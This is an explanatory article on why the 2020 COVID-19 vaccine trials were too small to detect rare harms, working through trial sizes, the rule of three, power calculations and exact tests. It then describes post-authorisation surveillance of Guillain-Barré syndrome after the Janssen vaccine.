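# Rare vaccine side effects that the COVID-19 trials could not detect, and what they imply for testing AI systems

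## The 2020 vaccine trials and what they were built to measure

COVID-19 is an infectious disease, mainly of the airways and lungs, caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By 19 November, there had been more than 56 million confirmed cases and 1.3 million deaths worldwide, and no vaccine had US approval (Pfizer, 2020). By the end of February 2021, regulators in the United States or Britain had authorized four vaccines, from these developers: Pfizer and BioNTech, Moderna, Oxford University and AstraZeneca, and Johnson & Johnson's drug company, Janssen.

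All four vaccines had gone through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Researchers learned with great confidence that the vaccines prevented COVID-19, and they learned a good deal about the sore arms, headaches and fevers that followed the injections. They could not learn whether a vaccine would seriously harm one recipient in 100,000, because the trials were not designed to be large enough to detect such a rare harm.

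### Two types of vaccine

All four vaccines train the immune system to recognize the spike protein, which SARS-CoV-2 uses to attach to and enter human cells. They carry genetic instructions for the protein, rather than the protein itself, into the recipient's cells, which then make it for a while.

Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines carry the instructions for making the spike protein as messenger RNA (mRNA), the short-lived molecule that cells use to make proteins. RNA breaks down easily, so the makers wrap it in tiny balls of fat called lipid nanoparticles. According to Pfizer, muscle cells near the injection take up the particles, the RNA escapes into the fluid inside the cells, and the cells translate it into spike protein. The protein settles in the cells' outer membranes, where the immune system detects it and starts to make antibodies. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine for any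 disease before the pandemic.

AstraZeneca used a chimpanzee adenovirus as the carrier, or vector, and Janssen used a human one (type 26). Adenoviruses are a family of viruses that often give people colds. The makers disable the virus so that it cannot multiply, and insert the gene for the spike protein. The virus delivers that gene to the cell as DNA. The cell copies the gene into mRNA, then makes spike protein much as it does after an mRNA vaccine.

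### How the trials worked

Vaccine makers test on people in three phases, each larger than the last. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take different doses so that researchers can choose one and catch any obvious danger. Moderna began with 45 healthy adults, split equally among doses of 25, 100 and 250 micrograms. According to the review *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines*, antibody levels rose with the dose, but three people on the highest dose reported severe adverse effects. Moderna used 100 micrograms in its large trial.

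Phase 2 enrolls a few hundred people. Pfizer's had 360, and the company checked their antibodies and short-term side effects. Phase 3 is the first phase that can show whether vaccinated people fall ill less often, because a trial needs thousands of volunteers for enough of them to catch the disease. In 2020 the companies moved through these phases very quickly. Moderna started phase 1 on 16 March, phase 2 in May and phase 3 in July, according to the position paper *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. Pfizer ran all three phases under a single protocol.

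Phase 3 trials assign participants at random to receive the vaccine or to join a comparison group. With large groups, this randomisation makes the two groups similar in age, health, job and habits, and even in characteristics that nobody recorded. If more people then fall ill in one group, the cause is either the vaccine or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The comparison group usually gets a placebo, an injection of salt water. *Efficacy and safety of four COVID-19 vaccines in preventing SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Morón-Duarte, Chacón and colleagues, 2022) reports that control participants in AstraZeneca's trials got either salt water or a meningitis vaccine. Like the COVID-19 vaccine, the meningitis vaccine makes the arm sore, so its recipients find it harder to guess which group they are in.

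Participants who guess that they had the vaccine may take more risks or blame it for every headache. Trials therefore use blinding, which means that neither the participants nor the staff who assess them are told who got the vaccine. At Pfizer, the staff who ran the study stayed blind to individual assignments, and a small separate team unblinded the data for the regulators.

An *adverse event* is any medical problem that follows vaccination, whatever its cause. An *adverse reaction* is an adverse event that the vaccine caused. A heart attack a week after an injection is an adverse event, but a doctor looking at a single patient often can't tell whether the vaccine caused it, since people also have heart attacks without being vaccinated. The placebo group shows how often the same problem occurs without the vaccine.

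The table lists the main trials. "Authorisation" means emergency authorisation, a regulator's permission to use a product during a declared emergency before it has a full licence.

| Vaccine | Type | People given vaccine | People in control group | Doses | Median follow-up at authorisation | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 21,720 | 21,728 | 2, 21 days apart | about 2 months | December 2020 (US) |
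| Moderna | mRNA | 15,210 | 15,210 | 2, 28 days apart | about 2 months | December 2020 (US) |
| AstraZeneca | adenovirus vector | 12,282 | 11,962 | 2 | 3.4 months | December 2020 (UK) |
| Janssen | adenovirus vector | 21,895 | 21,888 | 1 | about 2 months | February 2021 (US) |

Pfizer randomised 43,548 people, of whom 43,448 had an injection. HealthDay (2021) reported Moderna's group sizes as the numbers randomised. AstraZeneca pooled four trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa. AstraZeneca's counts are the safety groups, which Morón-Duarte and colleagues took from an analysis updated after authorisation. Its follow-up figure is from the earlier interim analysis, as summarised in Medznat's *Study evaluates safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine against COVID-19*.

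### Why the trials had tens of thousands of people

The trials' main purpose was to measure efficacy, the share of illness that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness in the vaccinated ÷ rate of illness in the placebo group)

In Pfizer's main analysis, 8 vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19 during 2,214 person-years of observation, compared with 162 people on placebo during 2,222 person-years. (A thousand people watched for a year make 1,000 person-years.) The rates were 3.6 and 72.9 cases per 1,000 person-years, a ratio of 0.05, which corresponds to an efficacy of 95%.

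The whole result rests on 170 sick people. Tens of thousands of others stayed well, and because the two groups were nearly equal in size they almost cancel out of the ratio. They also do little to make the result more certain. If *a* vaccinated and *b* unvaccinated people fall ill in groups of equal size, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly

(*a* ÷ *b*) × exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

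and the number of participants appears nowhere in it.

In its October guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the companies that a vaccine needed an efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. By the formula, a trial with 170 cases, 56 in the vaccinated group and 114 on placebo, would just pass, with an efficacy of 51% and a lower end of 32%. A trial a tenth the size, with 17 cases split 5 to 12, would give a higher estimate of 58%, but the lower end would fall to about −18%, so the researchers could not rule out that the vaccine did nothing. Pfizer had planned its final analysis for when 164 cases had occurred.

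A trial of a very effective vaccine needs far fewer cases. *How small clinical trial sample sizes can offer important findings* (Joi, 2020) describes a 2015 Ebola vaccine trial that produced a result after 16 cases. But in the summer of 2020 nobody knew that the COVID-19 vaccines would be so effective, so the companies had to plan for less effective ones.

The number of volunteers a trial needs depends on how many cases it needs and how quickly unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease. In Pfizer's placebo group, 162 of 17,511 people caught it over an average of 46 days, a little under 1%. At that rate, a placebo group of 3,000 would have had about 28 cases in the same time. Pfizer could have waited longer for more cases, but people were dying, and enrolling more volunteers produces cases sooner. The news outlet Roll Call reported that Pfizer first planned for 30,000 volunteers and raised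 the figure to 44,000 in September 2020. Pfizer said the larger number served "to accrue sufficient COVID-19 cases to conduct a timely efficacy assessment".

No similar calculation determined how many participants the trials needed to assess safety. FDA typically wants safety data on at least 3,000 vaccinated people before it licenses a vaccine against an infectious disease. For COVID-19, it expected that any trial large enough to measure efficacy would also provide an acceptable safety record. Pfizer vaccinated about seven times the usual minimum, but that minimum is meant for detecting fairly common problems.

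### What the trials showed about side effects

The trials provided excellent evidence on common side effects. Pfizer had 8,183 participants fill in an electronic diary for seven days after each injection. Among vaccine recipients aged 16 to 55, 83% had pain at the injection site after the first dose. After the second, 59% reported fatigue and 52% headache, compared with 23% and 24% in the placebo group, who were injected with salt water. Subtracting the placebo rates shows that the vaccine itself accounts for fatigue in about 36 people in 100 and headache in about 28. Most of these complaints passed within days. Moderna's vaccine had harsher side effects. The review *COVID-19 vaccines for patients with cancer* reports severe reactions in 21.6% of vaccinated people, against 4.4% on placebo.

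Less common reactions also showed up. Sixty-four of Pfizer's vaccine recipients, about 3 in 1,000, reported swollen lymph nodes, compared with 6 people on placebo. The difference is large enough that the vaccine was clearly the cause.

"Serious" adverse events are a separate category that covers death, life-threatening illness, hospital admission and lasting disability. Morón-Duarte and colleagues counted 126 people with such an event among Pfizer's vaccinated participants and 111 on placebo. For Moderna the figures were 153 and 147, and for AstraZeneca 108 and 127. These numbers are reassuring, within limits. Pfizer's are compatible with no excess, but also with an excess of up to about 2 serious events per 1,000 people (arithmetic). The totals also combine every kind of illness, so a few extra cases of one unusual disease would not stand out.

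The counts for single diagnoses are very small. Moderna's trial had three cases of Bell's palsy, a temporary paralysis of one side of the face, among the vaccinated and one on placebo. Chance alone would put at least three of four cases in the vaccine group nearly a third of the time. *Safety and Efficacy of Single-Dose Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine against Covid-19* (Sadoff, Gray and colleagues, 2021) describes Janssen's trial, which had a more suggestive split. According to a digest by the University of Washington's Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 11 vaccinated people had events involving blood clots, against 3 on placebo, and the investigators could not tell whether the vaccine was responsible. Chance alone would put 11 or more of 14 cases in the vaccine group about 3% of the time. That would be some evidence that the vaccine caused clots if the investigators had been looking only for clots,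 but a safety review covers hundreds of diagnoses and will turn up several such splits by chance.

### The two-month rule

FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation when a product may be effective against a serious threat, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative exists. For COVID-19 vaccines, FDA also required phase 3 data with a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so up to half the participants could have had less. It also wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people monitored for serious adverse events for at least one month after completing the doses.

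Krause and Gruber (2020), two officials in FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Adverse events with a plausible link to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of the injection, so two months gives doctors time to see them begin and work out what they are. It also gives a first hint of whether protection fades early. For a full licence, FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up, and a WHO draft of the same month proposed three months of efficacy data for emergency use. Krause and Gruber acknowledged that the new technology in some of the vaccines could be an argument for waiting longer, but judged that long experience with earlier vaccines and the state of the pandemic justified two months. According to FDA slides, the agency's outside advisers broadly agreed that it should accept nothing less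 than this standard, and some had concerns about the two-month median.

The trials continued after the vaccines were authorised, but their placebo groups shrank as a result of the authorisation. Pfizer told FDA's advisers that it had an ethical duty to inform its volunteers of any authorised vaccine, and that those on placebo should be able to get the vaccine if they wanted it. FDA required each company to submit a plan for tracking deaths, hospital admissions and other serious events among people who would now receive its vaccine outside the trial.

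Two serious adverse reactions were discovered only after millions of doses because they were too rare to show up reliably in trial groups of 12,000 to 22,000 vaccinated people. The adenovirus-vector vaccines from AstraZeneca and Janssen can cause thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), a combination of blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna can cause myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, most often in young men.

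## How large a trial must be to detect a rare harm

Researchers may only want to see at least one case of a rare harm among vaccinated volunteers, so that a doctor can study it. Showing that the vaccine causes the illness takes many more people, because researchers then need clearly more cases after the vaccine than after placebo. Showing that the harm is rarer than some limit is a different problem, because most of the evidence comes from people who stayed well.

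### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose that a vaccine harms a proportion *p* of the people who receive it. Each recipient then has a probability of 1 − *p* of escaping. If *n* people get the vaccine and one person's illness has no influence on another's, the probability that all of them escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one falls ill is what remains:

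P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

The approximation on the right is very good when *p* is small, and *np* is the expected number of cases. A trial with one expected case has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a trial with three expected cases has a 95% chance. The table applies the formula to the 21,720 people who received Pfizer's vaccine.

| True rate of the harm | Expected cases among 21,720 people | Chance of at least one case |
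|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21.7 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

Pfizer and BioNTech gave a similar figure when they published their results on 10 December 2020, the day before the United States authorised the vaccine. They based it on the smaller set of volunteers, about 19,000 per group, who had a median of two months' follow-up. If the true rate of an adverse event was 1 in 10,000, they put the chance of detecting at least one case at more than 83% (the formula gives 85%). They added that the trial was "not large enough to detect less common adverse events reliably".

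Even these percentages are optimistic, because they assume that every recipient runs the same risk, researchers follow everyone for long enough, and doctors make the right diagnosis. When a harm falls mainly on one age group, as myocarditis does, *n* is effectively the number of participants in that group.

### The rule of three

If no case appears, the same formula shows which rates are still plausible. A common convention is to reject any rate so high that a trial of this size would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately e^(−*np*) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *np* = 3 and

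upper 95% limit on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. It came from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* The rule works for more than about 30 patients. At 30, it gives a limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

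For the COVID-19 trials, the limits are about 1 in 7,200 for Pfizer, 1 in 7,300 for Janssen, 1 in 5,100 for Moderna and 1 in 4,100 for AstraZeneca. If no vaccinated person in Pfizer's trial had a certain disease, the vaccine almost certainly didn't cause it in as many as 1 in 1,000 recipients, but it could easily have caused it in 1 in 10,000.

The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the trial's data, not an estimate of the true rate. Finding no cases among 21,720 people is plausible if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and certain if it is zero. The trial alone can't show which rate is closer to the truth, so researchers need other evidence, such as experience with similar vaccines.

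Researchers can also use the rule to work out how many people they need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is 3 ÷ *p*. Onakpoya's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* gives the example of a drug that seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, which requires 3,000 patients. A harm that affects 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 vaccinated people, about 14 times as many as Pfizer vaccinated in its trial. With an equal placebo group, the trial would need 600,000 volunteers. For a 95% chance of at least two cases, researchers would have to vaccinate about 474,000 people, and for at least three cases, about 630,000.

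Some vaccine harms are rarer still. The National Academies' *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010) mentions rates in the range of 1 in a million, and warns that even trials with 100,000 or more participants may be too small to detect harms that rare. If all 100,000 participants received the vaccine, the chance of at least one case would be about 10%.

### Showing an excess over placebo

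Onakpoya points out that these calculations assume the illness never occurs without the drug. Most illnesses do occur without it, which is why trials have a placebo group. To show that the vaccine is responsible, researchers need to find more cases in the vaccine group than chance would easily explain.

By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if a harmless vaccine would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The *power* of a trial is the probability that it reaches significance when the vaccine really does have an effect of a stated size. Designers often aim for 80%, and so accept that one such trial in five will miss the effect. If *p*₀ is the proportion of the placebo group who fall ill during the trial and *p*₁ the proportion of the vaccine group, the number of people needed in each group is

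*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

with *z*₁ = 1.96 for significance at 5% and *z*₂ = 0.84 for 80% power.

If researchers ran the same trial many times, the observed difference between the two groups would vary with a standard deviation of about √((*p*₀ + *p*₁) ÷ *n*). A result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard deviations, only half the trials would give a significant result. For 80% of them to do so, the true difference must be 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₀ equal to 2.80 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives the formula.

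If an illness affects 1 in 100,000 people in the placebo group and the vaccine doubles the risk, then *p*₀ is 0.00001 and *p*₁ is 0.00002. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001², or 2.35 million people per group and 4.7 million in all. If the vaccine instead multiplies the risk by five, the top of the fraction doubles, but the bottom becomes sixteen times as large because the difference between the risks is four times as large. The trial would then need 294,000 people per group, or about 590,000 in all.

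Black's *The costs and effectiveness of large pre-licensure phase III clinical trials* includes a table, from a 1994 textbook by Strom, that agrees with these results to within a fraction of a percent. The table gives the total number of people needed for 80% power, split into two equal groups.

| Rate of the illness without the vaccine | To detect a doubling | To detect a threefold rise | To detect a fivefold rise |
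|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,638 | 1,538 | 570 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,036 | 15,670 | 5,870 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 471,000 | 156,992 | 58,866 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,710,650 | 1,570,208 | 588,822 |

Each row is about ten times the one above because detecting a harm, like measuring efficacy, depends on the number of cases. Smith (2013), in *Determining the size of a vaccine trial*, uses the same formula to plan efficacy trials. McGill's *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates* lists expected cases instead of participants. To detect a doubling, a trial needs an expected 23.5 cases in the placebo group, and therefore 47 in the vaccine group. For a fivefold rise, the numbers are 2.9 and about 15.

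Pfizer's trial, with 43,448 people, was slightly too small to detect a doubling of an illness that affects 1 in 1,000 people. It was also too small to detect a fivefold rise in an illness that affects 1 in 10,000, and none of the other three trials was meaningfully larger.

The table can mislead a reader who thinks in terms of people harmed, because a harm that looks like a common illness is much harder to detect than an equally frequent harm that looks like a rare one. Suppose that a vaccine injures 1 recipient in 100,000. If the injury is an illness that otherwise affects 1 person in 100,000, the vaccine doubles the rate and the trial needs 2.35 million people per group. If the injury is instead indistinguishable from an illness that already affects 1 in 1,000, the vaccine raises the rate by only 1%, and the formula gives about 158 million people per group.

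Follow-up time matters too, because Strom's rates are per person per year. A trial that follows people for two months records only a sixth of a year's ordinary cases. For an illness that affects 1 in 100,000 people a year, that is 1 case per 600,000 people on placebo, and detecting a doubling over those two months would take about 28 million volunteers.

### Why one case proves almost nothing

If only one person in a trial develops a rare illness, and that person was vaccinated, this is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it. When the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size and the vaccine is harmless, a single case has a one in two chance of being in the vaccine group. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by five, the chance is five in six. A single case in the vaccine group therefore raises the odds of a fivefold risk, compared with no added risk, by a factor of only 1.7. The factor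 would still be just 2 if the illness never occurred without the vaccine.

There are also many rare illnesses. If a hundred unrelated ones each affect 1 person in 100,000 during a trial, a group of 21,720 people should include about 22 such cases even if the vaccine is harmless. Investigators who blamed the vaccine for each case would nearly always be wrong.

A doctor can sometimes judge whether a vaccine caused a single adverse event without comparing it to a placebo group. Pfizer's investigators attributed four serious adverse events to the vaccine: a shoulder injury from the injection, a swollen lymph node in the armpit, an abnormal heart rhythm, and tingling or numbness in a leg. The shoulder injury can be judged on its own because a badly placed needle can injure a shoulder. But abnormal heart rhythms have many causes, and one case in a trial of this size can't show whether the vaccine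 was responsible.

### Testing a handful of cases

The sample-size formula relies on the normal distribution, or bell curve. This describes counts such as 24 and 47 reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for counts such as 0 and 4, which move in whole steps, can't fall below zero and have a lopsided spread.

Suppose a trial has two equal groups and all four cases of a harm occur in the vaccine group. The usual normal approximation divides the difference between the counts (4) by the square root of their total (√4 = 2). The result is 2.0, just above the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. But if the vaccine were harmless, all four cases would still fall in the same group 12.5% of the time, as often as four tossed coins all match, so the result is not actually significant at that level.

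An exact test adds up the probabilities of the possible results instead of approximating them with a bell curve. For rare illnesses, the number of cases in each group closely follows the Poisson distribution, under which the probability of seeing exactly *k* cases when *m* are expected is e^(−*m*) × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!. If both groups follow it, then for a given total number of cases, the split between equal groups behaves like a series of coin tosses, and researchers can work out the probability by hand. Fisher's exact test, which many trial reports use, gives nearly the same answer when cases are this rare.

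With five cases in the vaccine group and none on placebo, the two-sided probability, which counts a lopsided split in either direction, is 2 in 32, or 6.3%. With six and none, it is 2 in 64, or 3.1%, so six to none is the smallest significant result. If there is one case on placebo, the vaccine group must have eight.

A paper from the International Network for the History of Neuropsychopharmacology (INHN) reaches the same threshold in a different way. Its example is a drug that causes a harmful event in 1 patient in 1,000, when the event never happens on placebo. If exactly the expected number of cases occurs, the result is statistically significant with 6,000 people in each group (six cases) but not with 5,000 (five cases).

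A trial may be likely to include a case of a harm but unlikely to prove that the vaccine causes it, because proof requires at least six cases. If a harm affected 1 recipient in 10,000 and never occurred without the vaccine, Pfizer's trial had an 89% chance of containing at least one case but only about a 2% chance of containing at least six. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least six was roughly 1 in 8 million. A trial needs an expected 7.9 cases for 80% power, so Pfizer's could reliably prove only harms that affected at least about 1 recipient in 2,700. The same power at 1 in 100,000 would require vaccinating 790,000 people and giving as many a placebo. *Vaccines After an Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* makes a similar judgement without the calculation: trials of 30,000 to 44,000 people could reasonably describe short-term effects more common than about 1 in 1,000, but left uncertainty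 about rare ones.

Pfizer used an exact test for one feared harm. Some earlier vaccines against other diseases had made later infections worse, and the company wanted to stop the trial quickly if this one did the same. The test was one-sided, so it counted only splits of severe COVID-19 cases that went against the vaccine. It gave the probability that a harmless vaccine would produce a split at least as unfavourable as the one observed. Pfizer planned to stop the trial if this probability was 5% or less, and to raise an alert if it was below 11%. With equal groups, three severe cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would not have triggered either response (12.5%), four to none would have caused an alert (6.3%) and five to none would have stopped the trial (3.1%). The company could act on so few cases because it had chosen one outcome in advance. Nine of the ten severe cases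 that occurred were in the placebo group.

Statisticians disagree somewhat about which exact test to use. A *conditional* test treats the total number of cases as fixed, as in the coin-toss calculation, while an *unconditional* test also accounts for other totals that might have occurred. A guide from the Chinese University of Hong Kong compares a conditional "C test" with a more complicated "E test" and reports that the E test is more powerful, so it needs fewer people. The number needed is still of the same order of magnitude.

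The table above is still useful despite the weakness of the normal curve. In a trial of the size it gives for a fivefold rise at 1 in 100,000, the conditional test has a power of about 78% instead of 80%. The formula is good enough for planning a trial with around 18 cases, but the normal curve is unreliable for analyzing a trial that has produced only four.

### Ruling a rate out

A trial that finds no significant increase in harm has not shown that a vaccine is safe. If two vaccinated people and one person on placebo get a rare illness, the difference is far from statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a vaccine that multiplies the risk by ten. *Comparison design and evaluation power in cohort and self-controlled case series designs*, which covers safety studies after authorisation, warns that without calculating the sample size beforehand, researchers may not be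 able to tell whether there is no effect or the study was too small to detect one.

To show that a vaccine is safe, researchers can start by assuming that it raises the risk by more than a chosen factor, and declare it sufficiently safe only if the data contradict this assumption. *Statistical approaches to establishing vaccine safety* (Dragalin, Fedorov and Cheuvart, 2002) found that when researchers set the sample size of such a trial with the normal approximation, the true error rate exceeded the planned one. This means the trial would pass a vaccine whose risk is above the limit more often than planned. The paper recommended tests based on the Poisson distribution for rare events.

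Ruling out a doubling of a rare harm also takes very large groups. McGill gives a formula for the number of cases needed to make an estimate precise to within a given factor. For a harmless vaccine, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio will run from about 0.5 to 2 if each group has 16 cases. If the harm normally affects 1 in 100,000 people, that requires 1.6 million people per group. A trial of that size would still fail to exclude a doubling about half the time, because the estimate will often be above 1 by chance. For an 80% chance of excluding it, each group needs about 33 cases, and so 3.3 million people. On these assumptions, it is harder to rule out a doubling than to detect one.

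Vaccinating more people can't always solve the problem, because the rate of the harm without the vaccine may be uncertain too. In *Monitoring Rare Serious Adverse Events from a New Treatment*, Fay, Huang and Twum-Danso planned a study of a mass treatment for a parasitic disease. It would test whether adding albendazole to ivermectin caused more serious neurological reactions. In earlier data on ivermectin alone, 2 of 17,877 people had such a reaction, or about 1.1 in 10,000, but with so few cases the true rate could have been as low as 0.2 in 10,000. Giving the combination to more people would not reduce that uncertainty. Fay and colleagues calculated that, even with unlimited new patients and no added risk, the study couldn't reliably rule out any increase smaller than 5.6-fold. A COVID-19 trial with only one or two cases of an illness in the placebo group has the same difficulty.

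They proposed testing the difference between the rates instead of their ratio, and accepting the combination if it added fewer than 5 reactions per 10,000 people. When the baseline rate is very small, the ratio can be huge even though hardly anyone is harmed, so the difference is often the better guide for public health. Their design allowed three verdicts: the new treatment was worse, it was not worse by more than the margin, or the study was inconclusive. Under this design, the 2020 vaccine trials would have been inconclusive about a harm near 1 in 100,000.

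Regulators and trial statisticians increasingly avoid giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a vaccine causes a rare harm. According to FDA slides on adverse events of special interest, which are conditions researchers decide in advance to watch for, the focus is typically on estimating the risk and its uncertainty, not on testing a hypothesis. The review *Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design* advises against underpowered tests and suggests looking for safety signals, which are evidence of possible harms that deserve further investigation.

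In November 2020, Pfizer said that the independent committee monitoring its trial had reported no serious safety concerns. This was accurate and valuable, since it meant that experts with access to the unblinded data had found no reason to stop the trial. But if the vaccine caused a new disease in 1 recipient in 100,000, a trial of this size would still have had an 80% chance of producing no cases. The clean result should therefore have reduced the odds of such a harm by only about a fifth. Someone who had put the probability at 10% before the trial should have put it at about 8% afterwards. The same result would have almost ruled out a new disease in 1 recipient in 1,000.

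Vaccine researchers had met this problem before. Black notes that large trials of two rotavirus vaccines found no evidence of a raised risk of a bowel obstruction, but the risk appeared after licensing. Discussing an earlier rotavirus vaccine in *Adverse events and vaccination*, Jacobson and his colleagues (2001) called the late discovery of rare harms "mathematically predictable". They argued that a trial of 10,000 people can measure efficacy very well, but that there are enough cases of such harms to detect only after hundreds of thousands of doses.

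## How rare harms are detected once millions are vaccinated

Once a vaccine is in public use, researchers can study far more vaccinated people than in a trial. By 21 April 2021, less than two months after the United States authorised Janssen's vaccine, Americans had received 7.98 million doses, about 360 times as many as in the company's trial. But there is no placebo group, so researchers need another way to estimate how many people would have fallen ill without the vaccine.

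Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS) after Janssen's vaccine is a good example of how rare harms are detected. In GBS, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, causing weakness that typically spreads up the body. *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* (Abara, Gee and colleagues, 2023) puts its normal frequency at 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 people a year. About two-thirds of patients report a stomach or airway infection in the three weeks before symptoms begin. Researchers had found a raised risk after the 1976 swine flu vaccine, so GBS was an obvious condition to watch for in 2021.

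### Reports from doctors and patients

Detection often begins when a doctor sees an unusual illness soon after a vaccination and reports it. American doctors send these reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Patients, relatives and manufacturers can also report, whether or not they think the vaccine was responsible. Trained coders label each report with standard medical terms so staff can search for a particular illness. Britain's equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme, and the European Medicines Agency collects reports from across the EU in a database called EudraVigilance.

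All three are *passive surveillance* systems, meaning they contain only reports that people choose or are required to send in. Their great advantage is that they cover whole countries and every kind of illness, including those nobody thought to look for.

The most obvious fault is under-reporting. US health care providers had to report every death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever the cause. Yet *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) found only 88 reported deaths after those 7.98 million doses. Roughly 1 in 100 American adults dies each year, so about 1,500 of 8 million adults would die in an average week. Recipients were probably healthier than average, but surely not by enough to explain the gap. The median time from vaccination to a reported death was two days, which suggests that people mainly report deaths that happen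 soon after an injection.

Publicity can cause the opposite problem, because doctors who hear about a possible side effect in the news may report cases that they would previously have blamed on something else. FDA's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome (GBS) after Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) lists this "stimulated reporting" among the limitations of VAERS, along with missing data, unverified diagnoses and the lack of an unvaccinated control group. A sudden rise in reports could therefore be due to news coverage rather than an increase in illness.

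CDC also set up v-safe, which texted vaccinated volunteers links to short health surveys. About 339,000 Janssen recipients completed at least one, 15 times as many as received the vaccine in the trial. The surveys were useful for measuring common reactions such as fatigue, but they covered only people who had signed up, and the group was still too small to study harms that affect about 1 in 100,000 people. If volunteers said they had sought medical care, CDC staff phoned them and encouraged them to file a VAERS report where appropriate.

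### Deciding what counts as a case

Many reports of a suspected side effect turn out to describe something else. Shay and colleagues reviewed 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after Janssen's vaccine. CDC and FDA had confirmed four and were still reviewing four others. Counting all 79 would have made the rate look ten to twenty times too high.

Reviewers therefore apply a *case definition*, a written list of the symptoms and test results that a patient must have. For GBS they used the Brighton Collaboration's, which comes from an international group that writes definitions for vaccine safety research. The definition covers limb weakness, reflexes, nerve tests and the fluid around the spinal cord, and has levels of certainty from 1, the highest, to 4, a suspected case.

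Abara and colleagues searched VAERS for possible GBS after any of the three vaccines then used in the United States. They found 912 reports, obtained medical records for 806 and verified 295 at levels 1 to 3. A strict definition removes false cases, but it also excludes real ones that lack medical records, and some of the 106 patients without records probably had GBS.

### Comparing observed with expected cases

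To judge whether the number of cases is unusually high, researchers calculate how many would occur by chance:

expected cases = doses × risk window in years × background rate

The *background rate* is how often the illness occurs in comparable people who were not recently vaccinated. The *risk window* is the period after vaccination in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the illness. For GBS, researchers often use a 42-day window because most of the extra cases in 1976 began within five or six weeks.

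By 24 July 2021, VAERS had received 130 preliminary reports of GBS after about 13.2 million doses of Janssen's vaccine. In 123 of them, the illness began within 42 days of vaccination. The European Academy of Neurology summarises the analysis in *Association of Receipt of the Ad26.COV2.S COVID-19 Vaccine* (Ad26.COV2.S is Janssen's vaccine). Counting 42 days for each of the 13,209,858 doses gives 1.52 million person-years, but the analysts used 1.47 million, presumably because the latest recipients had not yet completed their 42 days. At a background rate of 2 cases per 100,000 person-years, the analysts expected 29.4 cases. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 123 ÷ 29.4, or 4.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.47 to 4.98.

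The excess was about 94 cases, or 7 per million doses. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but a wrong background rate, wrong diagnoses or distorted reporting might. The table compares calculations made with different assumptions.

| Calculation | Doses | Risk window | Background rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases | Observed cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, unverified reports to 30 June 2021 | 12.2 million | 42 days | 1.51 | 19.6 | 98 | 5.0 |
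| EAN's summary, unverified reports to 24 July 2021 | 13.2 million | 42 days | 2 | 29.4 | 123 | 4.2 |
| Abara and colleagues, verified cases to January 2022 | 17.9 million | 42 days | 1.51 | 31.2 | 73 | 2.3 |
| Abara and colleagues, verified cases to January 2022 | 17.9 million | 21 days | 1.51 | 15.6 | 59 | 3.8 |

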